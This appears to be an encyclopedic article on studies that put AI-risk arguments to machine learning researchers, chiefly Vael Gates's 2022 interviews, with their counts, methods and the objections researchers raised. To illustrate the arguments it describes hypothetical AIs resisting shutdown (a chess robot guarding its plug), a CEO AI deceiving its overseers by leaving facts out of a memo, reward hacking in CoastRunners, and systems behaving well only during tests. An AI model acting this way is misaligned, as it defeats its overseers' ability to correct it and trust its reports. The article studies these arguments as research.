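# Interviews and community surveys of machine learning researchers on arguments for AI risk

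## The two arguments and the kinds of study that tested them

Machine learning is the branch of artificial intelligence (AI) in which computers learn from data and practice instead of following rules a programmer wrote. Some people who work in the field and some philosophers think highly capable AI systems pose an existential risk, meaning they could cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human control over the future. Their case rests largely on two arguments. The alignment argument is that highly capable systems will fail to pursue exactly what their designers intended, and that this is dangerous. The instrumental incentives argument is that a capable system pursuing almost any goal has reason to stop people from shutting it off or limiting it.

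Both arguments were in print by 2014, but for years the evidence of how researchers responded to them was mostly anecdotal. In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, the computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2016) recalled that he had expected audiences to ask how to design safe systems, but some listeners instead stood up, red in the face, and screamed. Since 2022, a few studies have presented the arguments to machine learning researchers more systematically or polled them on the conclusion.

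### The alignment argument

As a chain of premises, the argument runs like this:

1. A highly capable system is very good at finding actions that score well on whatever objective it has.
2. Nobody can write down everything people care about, so the objective leaves something out or gets something slightly wrong.
3. Where the omitted things compete with the score, the system will sacrifice them.
4. The more capable the system, the bigger the sacrifice and the harder it is to undo.

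The owner of a hypothetical warehouse lets software plan the working day. The crew has ten hours to divide between packing (p) and rest (r), so p + r = 10, and it packs 30 parcels an hour. The owner asks for as many parcels as possible, so the score is 30p and the best plan is p = 10 and r = 0. The owner never asked for rest to be eliminated, but the score doesn't count rest, and each hour of it would mean 30 fewer parcels. If the owner notices and requires at least one hour of rest, the software will schedule exactly one hour, and the same problem will arise with the next thing the owner forgot, such as safe lifting.

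Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, gave the general form in 2014, in a passage quoted in AI Impacts' *Stuart Russell’s description of AI risk*. When a system optimizes a function of n variables but its objective depends on only k of them, it will often set the remaining variables to extreme values. If people care about one of those variables, the solution may be highly undesirable. In Russell's words, "you get exactly what you ask for, not what you want". (In the warehouse, n is 2 and k is 1.) The qualifier "often" is needed because the result depends on competition between the variables. The colour of the crew's gloves, for example, has no effect on the parcel count, so maximizing the count does not push it to an extreme.

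Russell stressed that this argument does not require the software to be conscious or hostile. The step from "imperfect" to "dangerous" needs more support. A warehouse manager can discard a bad timetable. To argue that a catastrophe could follow, one has to assume a system so capable, and able to affect so much of the world, that people cannot reverse what it does once they notice.

Russell was replying to *The Myth Of AI*, an essay by another computer scientist, Lanier (2014). Lanier imagined cheap, 3-D-printed assassination drones and thought it would make no difference whether terrorists or an AI program sent them out, because the danger lay in the drones and talk of autonomous algorithms distracted from it. Some of the researchers interviewed in 2022 had a related priority. They worried more about misuse, meaning harm done by people who use AI badly or maliciously, than about a system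 with the wrong goal.

### The instrumental incentives argument

This argument concerns what a system would do on the way to its goal:

1. A capable system has a goal that reaches some way into the future.
2. If people shut the system off or restrict it, the goal will probably go unmet.
3. A sufficiently capable system can work this out.
4. So it has reason to prevent the shutdown, whatever the goal is, and even if nobody gave it any wish to survive.
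5. People need to be able to shut off a system that misbehaves, so this is dangerous.

Some intermediate goals are useful for so many final goals that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. These include staying in operation, acquiring resources and keeping one's present goals from being changed. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who named this thesis instrumental convergence, illustrates it with tax returns in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). Hardly anyone has an urge to file one, but most people who owe one file it because trouble with the tax office would get in the way of nearly everything else they want.

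Bostrom credited the underlying idea to Omohundro. *The basic AI drives* (Omohundro, 2008) described a drive toward self-protection in systems with apparently harmless goals. Omohundro used the example of a chess robot in a conference talk that March, later published as *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009). The robot can't play chess once someone turns it off, so being turned off is disastrous for its goal of playing chess.

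Suppose a robot would win one game a day for 1,000 days, but there is a 10% chance that someone unplugs it at the very start. Its expected total is 900 wins. If it can give up one day's win to guard the plug and cut that chance to 1%, the expected total rises to about 989. A system that picks the action with the most expected wins will therefore guard the plug. The incentive disappears if the robot's goal covers only today's game or if the robot cannot affect the plug.

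Omohundro put the conclusion strongly, telling the audience that the robot would try to break into other machines, copy itself and steal resources. Bostrom made a more careful claim about what is likely for a wide range of goals and situations, and noted that software that can copy itself may have little reason to protect any particular copy, as long as something with the same goal carries on.

Omohundro also limited his definition of a "drive" to tendencies that will be present "unless explicitly counteracted". Designers could try to counteract them, for instance by giving the chess robot points for obeying its off switch. They would then have to specify that objective correctly, and the alignment argument is that they may not be able to. The two arguments are therefore separate but support each other, and Russell listed them together in the 2014 passage. Both reached a wider public that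 year through Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*.

### Who counts as a machine learning researcher

Machine learning researchers publish mostly at large annual conferences, so surveys of them usually recruit from conference author lists. Surveys have repeatedly used the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS) and the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML). *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues, 2021) reports a 2019 survey sent to 3,030 people who had had papers accepted at these two conferences. Of these, 524 completed at least part of the survey, a response rate of 17%. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) used the same two conferences in 2022 and six publication venues in 2023.

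This definition is convenient but has known gaps. Many conference authors are doctoral students, and the definition excludes engineers at frontier labs (companies that build the most capable general AI models) who do not publish. Publishing a paper at NeurIPS also doesn't make someone an expert on existential risk. Only about 10% of Grace and colleagues' 2023 respondents said they had thought extensively about the social impacts of smarter-than-human AI.

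The authors also work in very different subfields, and opinion varies between them. Deep learning researchers build and train neural networks with many layers, the technique behind today's chatbots. Reinforcement learning researchers train systems by trial and error with a numerical reward, so they routinely have to deal with badly chosen objectives. Computer vision deals with images and video, natural language processing (NLP) with human language, and robotics with machines that act in the physical world. Theorists prove what learning algorithms can and cannot do. Optimization researchers look for better ways to adjust a model to reduce its error, while those in inference estimate unknown quantities from data and how uncertain those estimates are. Interpretability researchers study how a trained model arrives at its outputs. Others work on robustness, privacy or fairness, which the analysis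 of the 2022 interviews grouped under "near-term safety". Research on aligning much more advanced systems is a separate specialism, and few people in these samples work on it.

### The studies in order of time

- In February and March 2022 Vael Gates interviewed 97 AI researchers, 92 of them a random draw from people who had submitted papers to NeurIPS or ICML in 2021, according to Gates's *Interviews*.
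- In the NLP Community Metasurvey, also from 2022, Julian Michael and colleagues polled NLP researchers on their own views and on what they thought their colleagues believed; Grace and colleagues give the turnout as 327 people from a target population of 6,323.
- The Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), which the research group AI Impacts runs, collected answers from 738 conference authors between June and August 2022 and from 2,778 authors in October 2023.
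- Gates and Collin Burns had 28 authors from NeurIPS, ICML and a third conference, ICLR, read and rate introductory texts on AI safety, and the results came out on 28 December 2022.
- In 2025 Severin Field, Raymond Douglas and David Krueger interviewed researchers at frontier labs and universities about AI that automates AI research.

Gates's interviews, the NLP poll and the first of the two ESPAI rounds listed here all came before OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, so they record what researchers thought before the public debate about AI risk grew rapidly. The rating study appeared four weeks after the release, and some of its readers may already have tried ChatGPT.

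The early date is useful because by late 2023 a respondent would almost certainly have heard about the subject, after two widely signed open letters on AI safety had appeared and governments had begun to discuss regulation. But the answers also soon became dated. Grace and colleagues asked when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Their respondents collectively gave a 50% chance of this by 2060 in the 2022 round, and by 2047 in the 2023 round. An interview from March 2022 shows what a researcher thought when GPT-3 was the best-known language model.

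### Four ways of asking

Earlier survey researchers asked about AI safety but did not test either argument. In 2019 Zhang and colleagues had people rate, from 0 to 3, how important it was to manage issues including "value alignment" carefully over the next ten years. Machine learning researchers rated value alignment lower than the American public did. But a low score could mean that a respondent had rejected the alignment argument, had never heard it, or accepted it but thought the problem was decades away. The newer studies use four instruments, each of which leaves a different part of this ambiguity unresolved.

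Surveys that ask for a **probability estimate** look the most precise. In the ESPAI, Grace and colleagues told participants to assume that machines better than people at every task will exist, and to divide 100% among five long-run outcomes, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The often-quoted 5% is the median answer for the last of these. An estimate shows a respondent's degree of belief, which a yes or no would hide, but not the reasons for it. We can't tell whether someone who wrote 5% was thinking of a misaligned system, was thinking of misuse, or just wanted a small round figure.

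Answers also depend on how the same question is presented. When Grace and colleagues asked in 2023 for the year by which such machines had a 50% chance of being feasible, the answers pointed to 17 years away. When they instead named the years and asked for the probabilities, the 50% point was 34 years away.

One item in the ESPAI presents an argument. Respondents read a summary of Russell's reasoning and then say whether it points to an important problem, how valuable it is to work on the problem today, and how hard the problem is. This is the closest any of the large surveys comes to the interviews. Still, a person can call a problem important and think the field will solve it in time.

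An **agree-or-disagree poll** produces a percentage that is easy to report and to compare across groups. The NLP researchers responded to the statement that decisions by AI systems could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war. Someone who puts the chance at 2% might agree or disagree, depending on whether they think 2% is enough to count as plausible. A "disagree" also doesn't show which step the person rejects: that AI will become capable enough, that it will go wrong, or that the damage could be so large. Because the statement comes without an argument, the result doesn't measure how persuasive any argument is.

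**Rating a text** puts more focus on how an argument is presented. In *What AI safety materials do ML researchers find compelling*, Gates and Burns asked how much readers liked each text, how much they agreed with it and how informative they found it, then combined the three answers into one ranking. This can show which of several existing texts researchers rate most highly. It is much harder to tell why, because the texts differ in author, length, tone and technical detail as well as in their claims. The combined score makes this harder still, since a reader may enjoy an essay and reject its conclusion, or agree with it because it claims very little. To isolate the effect of framing, a study would have to give different readers the same argument framed in different ways.

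In an **interview that presents an argument**, the interviewer explains the reasoning, asks for a reaction and then asks follow-up questions. Gates's interviews lasted 40 to 60 minutes, according to Gates's post *Predicting research interest in AI alignment*. They were semi-structured, with a fixed list of main questions and unscripted follow-up questions. Gates described the alignment problem, asked whether the argument seemed valid or invalid, and then did the same for instrumental incentives.

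Of the four methods, interviews best show which premise of an argument someone rejects and whether they have understood the argument. They also suit half-formed views. *Big Picture AI Safety* used interviews with 17 AI safety experts partly to capture ideas too ill-defined or intuitive for a survey.

Interviews have small samples and rely heavily on human judgment. Explanations of the arguments vary between conversations, and participants may, out of politeness, concede more to an interviewer than they would on a web form. The word "valid" is also ambiguous. A logician uses it when a conclusion follows from its premises, whether or not the premises are true, whereas a researcher on a video call may mean that the scenario is possible, likely, or worth somebody's time. To count the answers, an analyst reads the transcripts and labels each relevant passage, and another analyst might label some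 of them differently.

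## Verdicts in the 97 interviews of 2022

Vael Gates conducted the 97 interviews as a postdoctoral fellow at Stanford, having finished a doctorate in neuroscience the year before, according to Stanford University's biographical page *Vael Gates*. For each of the two arguments, slightly more than half of the people who gave an answer called it valid at some point in the conversation, but many of them also called it invalid at some point.

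### How Gates found the researchers

Gates (2022) explained in a June seminar talk that 86 of the 97 interviews belonged to an academic study that ran from 2 February to 4 March. The other 11 interviewees agreed in advance that Gates could publish anonymized transcripts. Six came from the same conference lists as the main group. Gates chose the remaining five, generally more senior researchers, because their opinions about safety seemed especially useful.

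The invitation was a cold email that offered payment and described a study of how productive and active researchers see AI and the future of the field. Its sample questions covered the biggest benefits and risks of AI, but it did not mention risks from advanced AI in particular. This was sensible, because an email about human extinction would have attracted people who already worried about it and put off people who thought the idea was silly. Gates chose whom to invite at random but recalls, roughly, that usually fewer than 5% accepted. Those who did were probably friendlier people with time to spare who wanted to talk about their work or earn some money, so we don't know how well their answers represent the views of everyone invited.

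Most participants were young men early in their careers. The group included 87 men and 8 women, and the median age, estimated from graduation dates, was 30. Thirty-eight of the 97 were doctoral students, and only three were full professors. About three quarters worked at universities, and 57 worked in the United States.

The timing of the interviews also affects how to read the answers. Russia invaded Ukraine while they were going on, and some researchers brought it up. Gates thought the war might have made the world feel less stable to them and influenced what they said about existential risk. People who said in February that progress was too slow for AGI had not yet seen PaLM, a large language model, or Gato, a single network that could play Atari games, caption images and stack blocks with a robot arm. Google and its sister company DeepMind published these in April and May, after the main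 study had ended.

### The script

Gates started with easy questions about what the researchers worked on, what excited and worried them most about AI, and what the world would look like at least 50 years from now. Most had not thought that far ahead. The researchers' worries at this stage included bias, surveillance, military uses and another "AI winter", a long stall in progress.

Gates next described AGI as a system with the cognitive abilities to replace people in all current jobs, including chief executive and scientist. Gates traced the deep learning boom from 2012, when the image-recognition network AlexNet set it off, to GPT-3, which could write, translate and do a little coding and mathematics. With more money and talent and better algorithms and hardware, Gates said, this approach might grow into very general systems, or it might hit a limit and need replacing. Gates then asked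 whether AGI would ever happen, by any approach, and if so when.

At some point in the conversation, 73 of the 97 interviewees (75%) said it would happen. Of those 73, 32% gave a date within 50 years, 40% said 50 to 200 years, 18% said more than 200 years and 28% gave a very wide range. The shares total more than 100% because several people gave more than one answer. Another 21 said only that it would never happen.

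Thirty people said "never" at some point, and nine of them also gave a date. The analysts went back to four of those nine conversations and found that the date came after the "never", which suggests that some people changed their minds during the interview. People could also have changed their minds about the two arguments.

Gates then asked interviewees to assume, at least for the sake of discussion, that such systems existed. Gates imagined owning a "CEO AI" and telling it to maximize profit while trying not to exploit people, run out of money or cause side effects. Gates said that researchers already find it hard to turn human values and intentions into mathematics that a system can optimize, and that this might still be hard in the future. Gates then stated the alignment argument in one sentence and asked for the interviewee's opinion.

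The alignment argument is harder to accept in this case than in the warehouse case, because the warehouse owner forgot about rest, while the owner of the CEO AI has named several things that matter besides profit. To accept the argument, one has to think that the list will still be incomplete, or that something will go wrong when a programmer translates "try not to exploit people" into an objective.

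Gates then extended the story to introduce instrumental incentives. People must approve any big plan the CEO AI makes, and they have asked for a one-page memo. The AI realizes that certain facts would lead them to shut it down, so it leaves those facts out because it would make less profit if it were shut down. Gates pointed out that nobody had given it an instinct for survival. Gates then asked the interviewee to judge the instrumental incentives argument as a whole.

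The CEO AI defends itself much less openly than Omohundro's chess robot, which guarded a plug, and its overseers still believe they are in charge. The example therefore addresses a common reply to the argument, that people will supervise the system.

Toward the end, Gates asked whether the researcher had heard of AI safety and AI alignment, whether they would work on alignment themselves, and whether they had changed their mind about anything. When there was time, Gates also asked about policy, colleagues and the public.

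*Interview with cvgig* (Gates, 2022) is a transcript of one of these conversations, held on 24 March with an anonymous computational neuroscientist. The neuroscientist "completely" agreed with the alignment argument and doubted that a society, or even one company, could ever settle on an objective. In response to the shutdown story, the neuroscientist said the outcome would depend on the objective, and thought it "pretty ridiculous" that a robot chief executive would maximize profit instead of people's happiness. But the neuroscientist also said that simple objectives have "pathological consequences" in large, complex systems, and compared them to the laws of robotics in Isaac Asimov's fiction.

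It is unclear whether this person accepted the instrumental incentives argument. They objected to the goal in the example, but the argument is supposed to apply to almost any goal, including happiness. They also seemed to expect roughly the kind of trouble Gates had described. Gates went on to the next question without settling the matter, but an analyst still had to tag the answer as "valid", "invalid" or both.

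Some people never heard the CEO AI story. *Interview with David Duvenaud* (Gates, 2022) is a transcript from 2 February, the day the main study began, and it includes neither of the CEO AI questions. Duvenaud, a machine learning researcher at the University of Toronto, had already spent hundreds of hours thinking about AGI. He told Gates that primates had once produced humans, who were slightly smarter than them and slightly "unaligned", and that no monkey now has any say in the future of monkeys. The final data include an answer on the alignment argument for 95 of the 97 people, so either Duvenaud is one of the other two or somebody inferred his answer from remarks like this one.

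### How many people accepted each argument

The counts below come from the tags on the transcripts. The last two rows follow from the others by subtraction.

| | Alignment argument | Instrumental incentives argument |
|---|---|---|
| People with an answer | 95 | 91 |
| Called it valid at some point | 55 (58%) | 55 (60%) |
| Called it invalid at some point | 58 (61%) | 51 (56%) |
| Never called it valid | 40 (42%) | 36 (40%) |
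| Called it both valid and invalid | at least 18 (19%) | at least 15 (16%) |
| Called it valid and never invalid | at most 37 (39%) | at most 40 (44%) |

For the alignment argument, 55 of the 95 people said "valid" at some point and 58 said "invalid". Only 40 people never said "valid", so at least 18 of the 58 who said "invalid" must also have said "valid". The true number could be higher, because the 40 may include people who gave some other answer, such as that they were unsure. For the instrumental incentives argument, 51 people said "invalid" and 36 never said "valid", so at least 15 gave both verdicts.

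*Interviews*, the project's own summary, describes participants as "pretty split" on both arguments. Nearly a fifth of the people who judged the alignment argument, at the very least, took both sides during a single conversation, so they don't fit the two camps of about equal size that most readers will picture.

The percentages depend heavily on how one counts people who gave both verdicts. To compare groups, the analysts put everyone who had ever said "valid" in the "valid" group, so 58% counted as accepting the alignment argument. Had they instead put everyone who had ever said "invalid" in the "invalid" group, 61% would have counted as rejecting it. Someone could therefore cite the same 95 people to claim that most researchers accept the argument or that most reject it. The fairest short summary is that at most 39% accepted it without ever rejecting it, at most 42% never accepted it,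 and the rest, at least 19%, did both.

Some researchers with both labels probably changed their minds, as seems to have happened with AGI. Others may have accepted only half of the claim. Each argument ends with "and this is dangerous", so a researcher can agree that a system won't do what its designers intended and still think the results will be manageable. When Gates put the instrumental incentives question to the seminar audience in June, one listener typed "Yes, on the incentive, unsure of the danger." A researcher who said this in an interview could easily have received both labels. The totals don't show how many people are in each group. This matters because someone who came round after ten minutes of discussion has a different view from someone who never believed in the danger.

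The final counts also don't support Gates's remark in that talk, made while the analysis was still in progress, that researchers were "much less agreeable" about instrumental incentives than about the earlier questions. Each argument was accepted by 55 people. Fewer people have an answer on instrumental incentives, partly because some conversations ran out of time, but counting every missing answer as a no would make the share 55 out of 97 for both arguments. Gates may have been remembering how strongly people objected, which a "valid" or "invalid" tag does not record.

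Researchers who accepted one argument often didn't accept the other. *Predicting researcher interest in AI alignment* (Gates) uses a main measure of sympathy that requires a researcher to have called each argument "valid" at least once, at any point. Among the 68 people in academia who answered both questions, 44% met it, and the share in industry was a little lower. Each argument separately had a majority, but less than half accepted both. The case for existential risk needs both arguments. People can keep correcting systems that have slightly wrong goals if those systems have no reason to resist correction. And there is much less reason to shut down a system that does exactly what people want, even if it would resist.

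### The interviewer's part in the answers

Gates was not neutral about AI risk. When asked in June about hopes and worries for AI, Gates spoke of "a very good possibility that we'll die early from AGI". The interviews often turned into debates, which is more of a problem than the belief itself, since someone who holds it can still report faithfully what other people say. When a researcher said that people could physically stop a dangerous system, Gates would often reply that a system as smart as a human might see this coming and prepare for it.

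Researchers who called the argument "valid" in these interviews may therefore have been responding to the argument plus several rebuttals from someone who knew the subject well. Their answers are weaker evidence of how a researcher would react to the same paragraph in an article. But people who never accepted the alignment argument had often heard an informed advocate answer their objections, so their rejection is somewhat stronger evidence than a "disagree" on a web form, which offers no rebuttals.

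Interviewees did not necessarily know Gates's own views. The neuroscientist in Gates's transcript learned that Gates was part of the AI alignment community only after asking, at the end, what the interview was for. This probably reduced the temptation to please the interviewer but can't have removed it, since Gates had already mentioned a funded community working on the problem.

The June seminar gives a rough idea of how much the setting affects people's answers. Attendees had chosen to come, and they heard a 23-minute case for existential risk before Gates asked them the same questions. Nearly all the replies Gates read out on instrumental incentives were some form of "agree". Gates thought the attendees were more agreeable than the researchers in the study.

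The tags add another source of error. One person, who was not the interviewer, did most of the tagging, while Gates helped and sometimes made corrections. Neither was blind to information about the interviewee or the study that could bias their judgment. Nobody systematically checked the tags, and the analysts called the process "somewhat haphazard". If a second tagger had moved eight people from "valid" to "never valid", the number who accepted the alignment argument would have fallen from 55 to 47, just under half of the 95. At least 18 people are on record as saying both things, so eight changes are quite possible. Anyone who doubts the tags can redo most of the work, because *Interviews* reports that 83 of the researchers agreed to share anonymized transcripts.

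### Who would work on alignment

Gates also asked researchers whether they would consider doing alignment research, though the wording varied between interviews. Some people heard "Would you work on this?" and others "What would motivate you to work on this?" A few thought Gates meant safety research in general and answered that they already did some. Of the 55 people who answered, 13 were potentially interested and three already worked on alignment.

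Almost all of the 13 attached conditions, saying they would need to learn more first, or would need a more specific research question or some incentive. Gates reported that several described the field as at such an early stage that people were still working out what its questions were. Those who said no mostly had other interests and skills and felt the problem was somebody else's to address. Some wanted to see examples in current systems, and others thought they were too far from the forefront of AI research to be of use. One person had tried this kind of work and found it depressing without a community of colleagues.

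Of the 55 people with an answer, 13 (24%) were interested, but this overstates interest in the whole group. Gates tended not to ask people who had already said that AGI would never come or that the arguments were invalid, so as not to frustrate them. As a result, 68% of the people who never accepted the alignment argument have no answer to this question, compared with 33% of those who did accept it. For instrumental incentives, the figures are 78% and 25%. If none of the people without an answer were interested, the share would be 13 out of 97, or 13%. The true share is probably between 13% and 24%.

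Among the interviewees who answered both questions, 68% of those who had accepted the alignment argument said they were not willing to work on the problem, as did 69% of those who hadn't. Both groups are small, and the second consists of sceptics whom Gates thought worth asking anyway. Still, agreeing that the problem is real seems to have had little to do with wanting to spend a career on it. The neuroscientist, for example, agreed completely with the alignment argument but told Gates that they had their "own interests and priorities" and that this was something "to get to eventually". To change their plans, they would need strong evidence that very general systems were close, or a reason to think that their own research was making the danger worse.

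Gates came to suspect that many researchers had misunderstood the question as asking, roughly, whether they were free to add a project on alignment, as they understood the word, to their existing research. Gates concluded that a concrete technical problem close to their work would be more useful for recruiting them than a general philosophical argument. This seems right as advice about recruitment, but a researcher who takes up an alignment project because it suits their skills has not necessarily accepted the case for existential risk.

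### Five to six months later

On 29 July 2022 Gates emailed the 86 people from the academic study again with three yes-or-no questions: whether their transcripts could be shared, whether the interview had had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and whether it had caused them to take any new actions in their work. Of the 86, 82 replied, a high proportion given that the initial response rate was below 5%. Forty-two people (51%) reported a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 12 (15%) said they had taken new actions.

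For a conversation of an hour or less, 51% is a lot, but Gates did not ask which way beliefs had moved. A researcher would answer yes whether they had become worried about AI, had heard the best case for worrying and found it weak, or now expected AGI 20 years sooner but had no new opinion about its dangers. The figure shows that people found the conversation memorable, but not that it persuaded them.

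Another reason for caution is that people who had accepted the alignment argument during the interview reported lasting effects less often than those who hadn't. Of the 82 who replied, 47 had accepted the argument, and 45% of them (21 people) reported a lasting effect. That leaves 21 yes answers among the other 35 people, or 60%.

The analysts took this as a sign that even unconvinced participants found the discussion interesting. Many of the people who accepted the argument may also have already believed something like it, so the interview had less to change. Or the gap may be due to chance, since a difference of 15 percentage points occurs by chance fairly often in groups this small. The difference ran the other way for the instrumental incentives argument, where 54% of the 46 people who had accepted it reported a lasting effect, compared with 47% of the other 36.

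The results for the 12 people who took new actions are even harder to interpret. Nine of them had accepted the alignment argument, which fits the idea that people who accept the arguments act on them, but only five had accepted the instrumental incentives argument. Gates's question also did not say what counted as an action, so someone who had only read a few papers might have answered yes.

None of the 12 people who reported new actions had expressed interest in alignment research during the interview. They had either said no or given no answer on the subject. Of the 28 people in the follow-up who had said no, seven later reported new actions. At that rate, about three of the 11 interested people who replied would have done so too, but none did. Gates had no explanation for this. The numbers are too small to support one, but they do suggest that interest expressed on a video call is a poor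 guide to what someone does afterwards.

At the end of the interview, Gates had also asked some of the researchers whether they had changed their minds about anything, and 24 of the 58 with an answer (41%) said yes. This percentage too is inflated, because Gates tended not to ask people who seemed very unlikely to have changed their minds. Replies to the follow-up email suggest that these changes often lasted. Seven of the 19 people who had said no and later replied to the email also reported a lasting effect.

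### Trying to predict who would agree

Gates spent more than 40 hours examining relationships in the data to see whether one could predict how a researcher would respond. The aim was to learn which researchers people in the AI safety field should talk to.

Researchers who accepted both arguments tended to work at higher-ranked universities. The correlation was −0.37 among 67 people, where 0 means no relationship and −1 a perfect inverse one. It is negative because the best university has the lowest rank number. Researchers who accepted both arguments also had a higher average h-index, which is the largest number h such that a researcher has published h papers with at least h citations each. Those who believed that AGI would happen also tended to work at higher-ranked universities. Gates summed this up as more sympathy for the arguments "among top researchers".

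That conclusion is stronger than the evidence. An h-index grows over a career and differs between fields, so it partly measures seniority and subject. People who rejected the arguments were perhaps a couple of years younger on average, which could account for some of the difference. The bigger problem is the number of relationships the analysts tried. In one version of the analysis, they compared personal characteristics with answers in more than 360 pairs, and 17 passed the usual test of statistical significance. About 18 would be expected to pass even if none of the pairs were related, because one in 20 unrelated pairs passes by chance. The university result was the strongest of the 17 and would be worth testing on a new sample, but Gates did not correct for the number of comparisons, and one or two results that strong could easily appear by luck.

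In these interviews, university and industry researchers were about equally sympathetic to the arguments, and age had at most a small effect. The 2022 ESPAI, by contrast, had pointed to more concern among industry and early-career researchers. Differences between subfields were larger but so erratic that Gates called that part of the data "chaotic" and advised against trusting most of it.

It was even harder to predict whether the interview would have any effect months later. Neither a researcher's expectations about AGI nor their verdict on the arguments helped. The only good predictor was a question Gates asked some people at the end of the call. Those who said they had changed their minds were much more likely to report a lasting effect in July, with a correlation of 0.49 among 50 people. This result is stronger than the university one and much less likely to arise by chance. But it is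 less of a discovery, because it mostly shows that people who said the conversation had affected them said so again when Gates wrote to them five months later.

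## Objections and misunderstandings in the interviews

Researchers who rejected one of the arguments usually gave one of a few common reasons. *Interviews* lists five objections to the alignment argument and two to the instrumental incentives argument. Some people were more worried about other things. Most were answering on the spot and had not heard of AI alignment or thought much about the world in 50 years. Gates (2022), in *Transcripts of interviews with AI researchers*, described their objections as generally less carefully thought through than those of the five researchers chosen for their opinions about safety.

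In the June seminar, Gates (2022) paraphrased many of the exchanges, usually without saying whether the researcher conceded. The conversations with Duvenaud and the anonymous neuroscientist show in more detail how objections came up and what happened to them.

### Ordinary development and testing

A varied group of answers rested on the idea that developers will solve alignment in the normal course of building AI. The commercial argument for this is that nobody will buy a CEO AI that ignores its instructions, so a company that wants customers has to fix the problem first. Gates called this view "a point of confusion for me". Gates thought developers might well get steadily better at alignment without ending up with systems that fit all of human values, given who is building them and what those companies want.

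As a reason for doubt, the neuroscientist in Gates's transcript said that companies make money from small gains in performance over their competitors, so "that's what's getting paid right now", and that most papers at the big conferences show only that a method beats its rivals. Both the neuroscientist and Gates expected researchers to go back to studying how their systems work once progress stalled. But Gates pointed out that DeepMind and OpenAI kept getting surprising results from systems they did not understand. If the field studies its systems only when it gets stuck, it may start too late. The neuroscientist replied "I think it's possible" and remained sceptical that progress would continue.

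Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, has made a fuller version of the same case in public. Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, used language models to break the arguments of guests on Lex Fridman's podcast into premises. LeCun argued, among other things, that countermeasures have always followed technological breakthroughs and that advances in AI spread through the industry too quickly for anyone to keep a decisive lead. He concluded that people can manage the risks through gradual development. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, another guest, argued that an existential risk offers no second chance. Koçak and colleagues found that both men regard extinction as unacceptable and agree about the current state of the technology, but disagree about how fast capability will arrive and whether people can recover from failures. Ordinary development is a good answer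 to the alignment argument if failures come early and stay small, so a researcher who gives this answer is predicting that they will.

Other researchers said that developers would test a system before release and fix whatever went wrong. How much this helps depends on the kind of failure. Suppose a system makes a serious mistake once in every 10,000 tasks. A developer who runs 1,000 trial tasks has only about a 10% chance of seeing one, but a million tasks after release will produce about 100. More testing solves this problem, but it helps much less with an AI CEO that has worked out which behaviour gets it shut down, because that system has a reason to behave well in every trial.

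Gates meant the shutdown story partly as a reply to this objection. Gates told the seminar that trial and error has worked for people so far, but that if a badly aligned system resists being switched off, "we may only have one shot" at getting it right. Testing is therefore a reasonable answer to the alignment argument alone, but a much weaker one to the two arguments together.

The neuroscientist also worried about tests. Researchers can alter a picture so slightly that a person sees no important difference, but a network that usually classifies images well gives a bizarre answer. The neuroscientist thought these "adversarial examples" suggested that such systems "are not really doing what we think they're doing".

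### Objections about the objective

Many researchers said that future designers won't write an objective like the one in Gates's example, where a CEO AI is told to care mainly about profit. The example was open to this objection because a sensible company would not do that. Researchers raised the objection against both arguments, and it was one of the two most common objections to instrumental incentives.

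In the seminar, Gates described how designers had written a bad objective without meaning to. They wanted to train a boat to win races in the video game CoastRunners, and rewarded it for scoring points. The boat found a corner of the course where it could earn more points than by racing if it circled and collected turbo boosts as they reappeared. Designers therefore need to do more than avoid objectives they can already see are bad.

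An AI system could instead learn what people want by watching them. But Duvenaud told Gates that when a distracted driver has an accident, such a system may conclude that the driver "actually wanted to crash their car". Asking people directly is also unreliable, because they may be mistaken or lying, or unable to put into words something that matters a great deal to them. Sooner or later someone will tell the system to stop helping. Duvenaud saw no way around the choice this creates: the system must either take people at their word every time, and do little beyond the obvious, or sometimes overrule them for their own good.

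The objection that a system could be given a better objective than profit answers the instrumental incentives argument only if the new objective also removes the reason to avoid shutdown. Replacing profit with happiness does not, since a machine can't make anyone happy while it is off. Gates mentioned a more promising idea, leaving the system uncertain about its goal so that it has a reason to keep asking people what they want, but thought research of this kind was still at "a pretty basic level". A researcher with such a design in mind was answering the argument, whereas saying only that nobody would choose profit disputes just the example used to illustrate it.

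Some interviewees told Gates to stop worrying because alignment does not have to be perfect. Gates had encouraged this objection by asking about systems that fail to do "exactly" what their designers intended. Whether a small error matters depends on what the error is. In the warehouse with ten hours to divide between packing (p) and rest (r), suppose the day is worth p × r to the owner. The best plan is five hours of each, worth 25. Software that gives packing somewhat too much weight might schedule six hours of packing and four of rest, worth 24, and the owner would hardly notice. Software that leaves rest out of the objective schedules ten hours of packing and no rest, which is worth nothing. The objection holds for slightly wrong weights, but the alignment argument is mainly about things that designers leave out.

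Even a large error would matter less if people could correct it later. Gates thought a system with a reason to resist correction would leave them "stuck with whatever we've got". Duvenaud accepted that alignment would be imperfect but did not find this reassuring. Duvenaud told Gates that anyone could find something horrifying in any possible future, so being horrified by the future was "the best we can hope for". Some futures would still be more horrifying than others, and the aim was to avoid torture or a society that could never change.

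Other researchers pointed out that humans have alignment problems too. People want incompatible things and often behave badly, yet society survives, so perhaps misaligned AI would be no worse than misaligned people. Gates replied that most people have far less power than a very advanced AI would. People also share a biology and often much of their culture, whereas an AI could have much stranger values. More hopefully, Gates added that people design these systems and so have a chance to align them.

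Duvenaud's views on government support the reply about power. Duvenaud thought that oppressive regimes are already dangerous enough to ruin civilization permanently, and that "the only thing that saves us is that these governments are incompetent". If incompetence is what limits the damage that badly motivated people do, the comparison with humans is not very reassuring, because the alignment argument is about highly competent systems.

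### Oversight and the off switch

Oversight was also among the most common objections to instrumental incentives. Some researchers expected people to supervise the system, and others expected AI systems to check one another. Gates considered some form of human oversight "pretty key", but thought it would take more than having a person approve decisions. A system that reasons better than its supervisor could deceive them, as the CEO AI does with its one-page memo.

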